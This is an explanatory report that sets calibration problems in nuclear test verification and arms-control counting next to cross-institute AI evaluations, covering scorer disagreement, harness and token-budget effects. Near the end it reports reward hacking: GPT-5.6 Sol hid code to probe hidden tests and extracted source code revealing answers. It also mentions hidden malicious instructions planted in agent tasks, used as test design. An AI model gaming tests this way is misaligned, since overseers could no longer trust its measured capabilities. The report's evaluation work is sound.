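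From the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh argued in *Physics Today* that failing to account for geological differences had led to overestimated yields and false claims of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons. By the same method, about as many American tests came out above the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, roughly half the estimates should be higher than that.

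Another argument was that the largest explosions at the Soviet Union's Kazakh site grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier tests had already reached the limit, the later ones must have exceeded it. Alternatively, the earlier tests may have been below the limit, and the Soviet Union may since have moved its large tests there from its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya. Analysts could not tell from the seismic record which explanation was right without a reliable way to convert seismic measurements to yield.

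Officials and critics also interpreted the margin of error differently. It was usually given as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Robert Barker, who led the US side in talks on test limits, told Congress in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a government planning to cheat could not count on such an underestimate, since a 300-kiloton explosion would be estimated at 150 or below less than one time in 40.

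Their reply is weaker for smaller violations. With the same margin of error, a 200-kiloton test has about a one-in-five chance of an estimate at or below the limit. The chance that five such tests would all escape notice is less than one in a thousand if their errors are independent. The errors are not independent if the bias correction is wrong, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. A correction that is too small produces false accusations, and one that is too large can hide real violations for years.

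Analysts could reduce the random part of the error by adding other kinds of seismic wave. If they combine Z independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor K, the new factor F is given by

ln F = (ln K)/√Z.

Combining three independent methods of estimating a nuclear test's yield, each uncertain by a factor of two, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. At the Nevada site, researchers combined P waves with two other measures and reduced the factor from 1.45, for P waves alone, to 1.33. They could not expect similar accuracy at Semipalatinsk until they knew that site's constants. Jo and Wilson point out that repeated AI tests under fixed conditions have the same limitation.

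### The Joint Verification Experiment

The remedy was a calibration shot, an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site. It would serve as an anchor linking two scales of measurement, as shared tasks can in AI testing. The yield had to be measured without relying on seismology, or the calibration would have been circular.

Washington favored a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one containing the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a recorder on the surface tracks the cable's remaining length. Analysts use this record to calculate how fast the shock wave expanded, then estimate the yield by comparing the result with a formula based on past US tests. Scientists call such techniques hydrodynamic because rock close to the explosion briefly behaves like a fluid.

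CORRTEX, which US officials described as a direct measurement, also relied on experience with particular rocks. A one-metre error in the distance to the cable changes the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which part of the record analysts used. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton explosion in granite, estimates from a 4.5-millisecond stretch of the record ranged from about 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. A narrower stretch, chosen from experience with granite, gave an average of 60 kilotons.

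The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX at the Soviet site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, gives the argument for using CORRTEX, which was that seismology from a distance was not accurate enough for effective verification. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismology could also reach a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, once the site was calibrated.

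Moscow preferred seismic measurement. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that the two governments agreed in December 1987 to allow either method, on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons. They planned one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk, with both sides measuring on site at each. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* dates the Nevada explosion, Kearsarge, to 17 August 1988. The Semipalatinsk explosion followed in September.

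At each explosion the visiting team made hydrodynamic measurements. Soviet scientists also estimated the Nevada yield from distant seismic stations. According to press reports collected by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave 155–163 kilotons and the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty. That was reasonable, since even the highest CORRTEX figure was only 16% above the Soviet estimate, well within a factor of 1.3. But the readings from CORRTEX, Washington's preferred instrument, were above the limit, as some estimates for Soviet tests had been.

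Scientists outside the official teams also recorded the Soviet explosion. In *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) used recordings from four stations within 750 kilometres to estimate its yield at 118 kilotons. They measured Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, and estimated the yield using a relation from the Nevada site. Because Lg waves largely bypass the hot mantle under Nevada, applying a Nevada relation to the Soviet explosion is less misleading for Lg waves than for P waves, although the relation still needed checking against Soviet yields.

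The governments also exchanged historical data. The treaty's original protocol required each side, on ratification, to supply the yields of two tests for every geologically distinct testing area. Because the United States had not ratified the treaty, the exchange did not happen until June 1988, when the Soviet Union supplied the yields of five past tests. The United States did not publish them. Van der Vink and Paine contend that Moscow had given permission, but a former US negotiator said the two sides had never agreed on release. Other scientists could not check the calibration until a Soviet journal published many yields in 1989. A Norwegian station had measured Lg waves from four of those tests, and the yields estimated from these waves all agreed with the published ones to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, but the tests took place at the site in dispute.

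The original protocol would also have left each side with no independent way to check the yields the other reported. The new protocol of 1990 required calibration data and added on-site measurement, so a government could check the figures it received. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union carried out its last test a month later, so there was little chance to test the new procedures on Soviet explosions.

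A seismologist with better constants can recalculate the yield of a past test from its old seismogram, and work on the Semipalatinsk records has continued for decades. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) presents a new relation that closely fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Both supported further limits on testing, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their work is not independent of it. Their account of officials' motives is much more open to argument than the need for a bias correction, which the Air Force's own panel had accepted in 1977.

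### Counting rules for warheads

While seismologists tried to get closer to the true yield, the negotiators of START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, often settled for a number that both sides could check. For counting purposes, they assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads and multiplied it by the number of missiles deployed. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the result as "not necessarily an actual count".

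START I had separate counting rules for bombers. It counted an American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one as eight, although it could carry up to 16. These lower counts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. Bombers not equipped for such missiles counted as one warhead each.

New START, which took effect in 2011, changed both methods. Each side declared the number of warheads actually on its deployed missiles, but every deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count.

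The table applies both treaties to an invented American force of 100 missiles and 20 bombers. START I counts each missile as carrying eight warheads, but each actually carries five. Each bomber can carry 20 cruise missiles.

| | START I count | New START count | Weapons the force could carry as equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles | 800 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 bombers | 200 | 20 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 520 | 900 |

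The total falls by almost half between the treaties, although no weapons are removed. Both sides follow the same rule, so each count is comparable across countries, but neither count gives the size of the force. The comparison is fair only to the extent that the rule distorts both forces similarly. START I counted the main cruise-missile bombers on both sides as carrying half the weapons they could, whereas New START's bomber rule favored the side that relied more on bombers.

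A counting rule also needs data that the other side can check. Under New START, the two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads individual missiles carried. In a "Type One" inspection, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host country could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

The treaty allowed ten of these inspections a year. Suppose a government puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and inspectors choose ten at random. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it cheats on only 1%, the chance falls to about 10%. The inspections were therefore a reasonable check on large-scale cheating but a weak check on cheating with a few missiles, which would also have made less difference to the military balance.

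Austin Long, a former Defense Department official, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that inspections had also helped US intelligence understand the structure of Russian forces, and that Russia had learned about American forces in the same way. But the inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

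New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Washington called for a "modernized" treaty (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Within a week, Russia had offered to keep to the old limits if the United States did the same (Wolf, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*, 2026). Such a pledge would keep the limits and the counting rules but would not by itself bring back the lists and inspections. Each government would again have to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence, which are better at finding missiles and bombers than at counting the warheads inside a missile.

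### The UN form for military spending

The UN Report on Military Expenditures is open to more countries, since every UN member state can take part, but it is voluntary. The standardized form is a grid that divides spending by type in its rows (personnel, operations and maintenance, procurement and construction, and research and development) and by force in its columns (land, naval, air and other). Governments can choose a simplified form or report a single figure, and those with no military spending can file a "nil report", according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Military Expenditure*.

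The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditure* (2025) covers reports from 62 governments, about a third of the membership. Twenty-three used the standardized form, 23 the simplified one and seven a single figure, while eight filed nil reports and one used another format. The previous year's report covered 54 governments. Secrecy only partly explains the low numbers. Most states already publish information on their military spending at home, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *A Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report*.

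Two governments can fill in the same form honestly and still report different figures for similar forces. Suppose each spends $10 billion on its soldiers and their equipment. The first also pays $1.5 billion in military pensions from its defence budget and counts a $1 billion border force as military, so it reports $12.5 billion. The second reports only $10 billion because it pays military pensions through social security and places its border force under the interior ministry. Tighter definitions could correct this, but they would mean extra work for officials whose national accounts use different categories.

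Prices are harder to standardize. If one country has 50,000 conscripts at $2,000 a year and another has 50,000 volunteers at $30,000, the first reports $100 million for pay and the second $1.5 billion. Both figures are correct as spending but misleading as measures of military strength, for the same reason that Soviet defence looked different when priced in dollars and in roubles. To compare strength, a reader also needs the number of soldiers.

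The UN form has no equivalent of a calibration shot. Governments could price an identical unit, such as an infantry battalion with specified pay grades, equipment and training, alongside their usual accounts. Comparing two countries' prices for that unit would help readers separate differences in cost from differences in size, although a battalion's price could not be used to calibrate the price of submarines. Current efforts focus on participation. UNODA and SIPRI ran a training workshop in April 2026 to increase the number of reports, and UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) encourages governments to describe problems with the standardized system and their reasons for not submitting data.

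## Joint tests in which several institutes assessed one model

In the joint nuclear tests of 1988, two governments measured the same explosions. Government AI institutes have since done something similar by testing the same model and comparing their scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, has published three of these exercises. They were mainly meant to improve test methods, so the differences between assessors are more interesting than the models' scores.

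### The pilot of 2024

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the three benchmarks they used. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model will invent an answer. MMMLU covers 14 languages, and only the US institute ran it.

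The model is now old, and the institutes acknowledged at the time that GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0 were probably too easy for it, so the scores are no guide to current frontier models. The useful finding, which concerns method, is that three competent teams gave one model the same questions and got different results.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to output parsing, which is how a program finds the final answer in the model's text, and to the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) the model could write. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit,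 even if its reasoning is good. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD 2.0. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and the errors are those the institutes stated.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
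| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | None | Yes | Prescriptive, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The average is 77.8, and the scores lie 0.3 and 4.5 points below it and 4.9 above. The standard deviation between institutes is therefore

√[(0.3² + 4.5² + 4.9²)/2] ≈ 4.7 points,

which is more than ten times the stated errors. Three scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 30 points, but even the bottom of that range is six times the larger stated error.

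The stated errors are about as large as the number of questions alone would produce. SQuAD 2.0 has 11,873 questions in its public development set, and a score of 73.3% on that many questions has a standard error of about 0.4 points. This error estimates how far the score might move if the institute drew new questions from the same pool. It leaves out the effect of anything the institute held constant, such as the prompt, the token limit and the parsing program, the limitation that Jo and Wilson describe. Because all three institutes used the same benchmark, luck in the choice of questions is a poor explanation for the gaps between their scores.

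### Human and model judges in ten languages

The Network changed the design for its next exercise. Singapore ran the models in every language, and the other institutes helped translate the questions and grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of this work, which the Network first presented in Paris in February 2025. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations of prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages.

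A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable. Human graders judged the same responses, with each institute covering one to three languages. They disagreed with the model judge on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages the rate was 5% or less.

The most common cause of disagreement between the model judge and the human grader was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The model judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

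These percentages are less reassuring than they look. Human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over languages, so a judge that accepted every response would have disagreed with them about 21% of the time. The disagreement rate for Japanese is not far below that.

The effect of language is also hard to separate from the effect of the graders. Japanese graders may have been stricter than French ones, and most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses. This is some evidence against a large grader effect, although the figure itself depends on graders' judgement.

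Canada's institute found a different problem in Cantonese. Its translators wrote the prompts for Hong Kong, but its graders applied Canadian law. One prompt, meant to test whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was invalid because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An assessor elsewhere could have correctly given the same response a different grade.

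The UK led a smaller cybersecurity strand, in which it ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the institutes agreed on all prompts before this test and used one software framework, so they spent much less time reconciling results than in the pilot. However, because only the UK ran the benchmarks, the test could not show how far other institutes' scores would have differed.

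### Judging agents

The third exercise tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks. The Network published first results on 17 July 2025, when it met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

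Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent but either contained a hidden malicious instruction, for example in a file the agent had to read, or left out information the agent needed to act safely. Human graders passed 46% of the first agent's runs on average and 23% of the second's.

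Two models also judged the runs. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that they disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average. About 35% of runs passed overall, so a judge that failed every run without reading it would have disagreed about 35% of the time, only about seven points more than the weaker judge. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The model judges were more lenient than the human graders in most languages, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

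How far a model judge shifts the final score depends on the direction of its errors as well as how often it disagrees with people. Suppose people pass 46 of 100 runs and the judge disagrees on 23. If its errors are evenly split, it will pass almost the same number. If it is too lenient in 20 of the 23 cases and too strict in the other three, it will pass 63. Two institutes using judges with the same disagreement rate could therefore report very different levels of safety.

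Human graders differed among themselves too. Some chose pass or fail in doubtful cases, while others more readily marked a run as impossible to assess. The report by Seah and colleagues contains two English pass rates for the first agent, 57.1% in Canada's chapter on Farsi and 60% in France's chapter on French. Excluding about eight of the 156 tasks as impossible to assess would raise the first figure to the second, but the report does not explain the difference.

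Canada's chapter also suggests that the pass rate may have partly measured incompetence rather than safety. Agents resisted hidden instructions more often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team suspected that this was because the agents were worse at following instructions and operating tools in Farsi. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

### Settings and environment bugs in the cybersecurity tests

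The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the cybersecurity strand on two open models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. The tasks came from Cybench, with 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and Intercode, with 79 easier ones. The institutes agreed on baseline settings of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied one setting at a time.

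The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. With the baseline prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Two alternative prompts had no statistically significant effect in the main analysis, but Model E's average on Intercode fell to 62.0% and 62.8% with them, and Model F's average fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one of them. Differences of this size could matter in a comparison between institutes, and the confidence intervals were too wide to rule them out.

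Removing one of the agents' tools also changed success rates only slightly. Both models worked around the loss, for example by running Python from the command line. But without the Python tool, Model E's token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold. An institute that set a tight token limit might have seen a much larger drop in success rates.

More tokens did not help beyond a certain point. Model E used up its allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the allowance to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because the model was mostly repeating itself. Model F tended to stop early.

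As temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed much less. This is probably because Model F had two further settings that restricted it to the more probable words at each step, and Model E had no such restriction. Two institutes that both report a temperature of 1.0 may therefore have tested under different conditions. The summary of findings at the end of the report contradicts the detailed results by attributing the decline to Model F, and UK AISI repeats this version.

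Bugs in the tests caused some failures. In one Intercode task, the prompt gave the file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents could not reach a file on the internet, although a person with a browser could, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such bugs in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on Intercode and 40% of Model F's.

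If every flagged failure would otherwise have been a success, Model F's score would rise from 56.5% to about 74% and Model E's from 67.5% to about 72%, which would reverse their order. These increases are upper limits, and the true effect was surely smaller, because a bug can be present without causing the failure and the agents could often have solved the task another way. But the ranking is still less secure than the 11-point gap suggests, and only the transcripts could show this.

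### Two institutes, the same scenarios

None of the later Network exercises repeated the pilot's simple comparison between institutes on a large scale. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a bilateral test with South Korea that came closer. It examined whether agents would leak sensitive data during routine work. Each institute ran the same 11 office and customer-service scenarios ten times on the same three models, in its own environment. Each scenario had a list of safety conditions, such as not putting a password in an email, and a run was "fully safe" if it met all the conditions that applied.

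| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore | Safety conditions met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 64% | 60% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order but differed by 22 percentage points on how often Model A was fully safe. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be under seven points. Runs of the same scenario resemble each other, so this estimate is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The institutes attribute it to differences in set-up and harness. People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the model judge on safety 18% of the time at both institutes, so there is no sign that one judge was much worse than the other.

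The scoring rule made the gap between the two institutes look larger. A run counted as fully safe only if it met every condition, so small differences in behaviour can add up to a large difference in fully safe runs. Measured by the share of conditions met, the institutes were only five points apart on Model A.

Model C is harder to compare. Korea excluded 41 of its 110 runs because they exceeded the step limit, and Singapore excluded 13. In Korea's remaining runs, 82% of the safety conditions never applied because the agent had not got far enough to break them. The 60% in the table is based on only 47 conditions.

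This bilateral test, published in January 2026, seems to be the most recent comparison of its kind. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a fourth Network exercise and found none (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). The Network has since concentrated on written guidance. According to NIST, its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first best-practice document around a 2026 meeting in Seoul.

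### How other sciences compare laboratories

Laboratories that measure lead in water or cholesterol in blood have compared their results for decades. In one common design, an interlaboratory comparison, many laboratories apply the same written method to identical samples, and each repeats the measurement several times. Statisticians can then divide the variance of a result into two parts:

s²(total) = s²(between laboratories) + s²(within a laboratory).

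Within-laboratory variation is what a customer would see if they sent the sample back to the same laboratory, while total variation is what they should expect if they sent it to a different one. AI developers and institutes usually publish something like the within-laboratory figure, but customers and regulators who compare reports need the total. The pilot's published scores, one per institute and benchmark, are too few to separate the two properly. The Korean and Singaporean test has repeated runs but only two laboratories, and chemists normally want at least eight.

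Proficiency testing checks the laboratories instead of the method. Each laboratory uses its usual procedure on a sample from an organiser, who calculates

z = (x − X)/σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X the value the organiser has assigned to the sample and σ the spread considered acceptable. A z between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for an investigation. Take the average of the UK and US scores on GSM8K, 95.6%, as the assigned value and allow a spread of one point. Singapore's first result would have had a z of −5.7 and its corrected one +0.6.

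A proficiency test would have caught the error, but its organiser would have collected all the results before any participant saw the others'. In the pilot, the institutes compared scores and then looked for the reasons they differed. This works well for finding a bug that makes a score unusually low, but poorly for finding one that brings a score into line with the rest, because nobody has a reason to look for it. The institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests, which would reduce this risk.

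AI testers have one advantage over chemists because copies of an open model are identical and do not degrade in transit, although the companies that host them may run them differently. Testers are at a disadvantage, however, because no model has a certified capability to serve as the assigned value. They can use the participants' average instead, but if most participants share a flaw, the laboratory without it will appear to be wrong.

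Only some of the member institutes have acted as separate laboratories. Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member in all three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran tests or variations in the agent exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method.

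The participants also shared their tasks and had mostly equal access to the models. Most of the models were open, so institutes could test them without the developer's permission. Independent auditors of a frontier model may choose different tasks, see different evidence and have different amounts of time, and the joint exercises do not show how much disagreement those differences would add. That extra disagreement cannot simply be added to the pilot's 4.7 points, because the institutes deliberately varied their prompts and may have disagreed more than they would in ordinary work.

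Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the model and lead at least one strand. Their reasons are fairness and independence, but this would also improve the statistics, because each institute that runs the model itself adds another result to compare.

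## How test conditions and scoring rules change one model's result

In the Network's joint tests, prompts, settings and graders often differed at the same time. Assessors can measure how much one condition affects the result by changing only that condition and testing the same model again. In 2026 they published such comparisons for the harness, the token budget and the treatment of cheating. Each of these changed the result enough to alter a verdict about a leading model. The comparisons are also relevant to a dispute over whether assessors should test all models under the same conditions or adapt the conditions to each model.

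### The harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the number people need.

In September 2026 ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and replace a long history with a summary (compaction). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness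 and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The table gives scores and costs by reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
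| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two best scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, where every score was near the top of the scale. An assessor who had tested reasoning effort in only one harness would have badly misjudged its effect in the other.

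ARC Prize's published testing policy is to base each score on a single run, so chance may explain some oddities, such as the Standard score being higher with no reasoning than with low effort. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but all twelve costs in the table are higher, so the results are a better guide to the actual budget than the policy is.

OpenAI had identified the likely mechanism in July, when it investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.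 OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI did not publish how much each setting contributed to the higher score.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code. For one maze game, Astra built a route-finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. Human players do remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so in that respect the Provider Adapter may be closer to the human test than the Standard harness is. But ARC Prize believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes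 it chooses to keep.

### The token budget: cyber ranges and time horizons

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one UK AISI range test, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. The 59% is probably a relative increase. If so, a model that averaged 10 steps under the lower limit could average about 16 under the higher one.

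AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why a low limit has this effect. AISI looked at 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and found the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each one. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person needs, roughly as

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that its cyber range "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

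When AISI raised the token limit on its narrower cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated time horizon at the frontier, for 80% success, rose about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. It would have risen at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only obstacle, so many failures on long tasks probably have other causes. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described the suite in an earlier analysis.

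The token limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the lower limit, they would double about every two and a half months at the higher one.

Extra tokens improve results on some benchmarks but not others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same harness throughout and allowing 5–30 million tokens per run. Larger budgets clearly helped on command-line tasks, Humanity's Last Exam (a test of expert academic knowledge) and advanced mathematics, although the mathematics set had only 12 problems. On HealthBench,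 a medical test, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. Similarly, in the Network's third exercise, doubling a budget of 2.5 million tokens barely helped an open model on Cybench. An assessor needs to find the budget at which scores level off before treating a score as the model's limit.

McFadyen and colleagues also varied what the model learned after submitting an answer. In one condition it received only an acknowledgement, while in the other it learned whether the answer was right and could try again, up to 999 submissions. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions from the exam, which was sensible because a model with feedback could have tried every option.

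Feedback on each attempt is realistic for an attacker, who can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but less so for a scientist with an unsolved question, because nobody can mark each guess. A score with feedback and hundreds of attempts is closer to pass@3 than to average accuracy, so this test condition also changes the scoring rule.

### Scoring: what to do with runs in which the model cheated

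METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours. For the same model behaviour, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that human reviewers had attributed to reward hacking, according to OpenAI's playbook.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon at 50% success in three ways.

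| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied result of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Failure |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | About as good as the model's other runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Success |

The estimates diverge because they score cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the assessor discards those four runs. Long tasks largely determine a strong model's time horizon, and METR has few of them. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative ones, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

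None of the three treatments gives the rate at which Sol would have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating runs as failures understates a model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks, while discarding them overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard. The first and third treatments roughly bracket the honest result if the reviewers found all the cheating. If they missed some, even 11.3 hours may be too high.

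METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement, and it also regards its task suite as unreliable above 16 hours. It instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so two assessors with the same tasks and the same rule for cheating could get different time horizons if one stated the prohibited methods more clearly.

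### Fixed conditions or best effort

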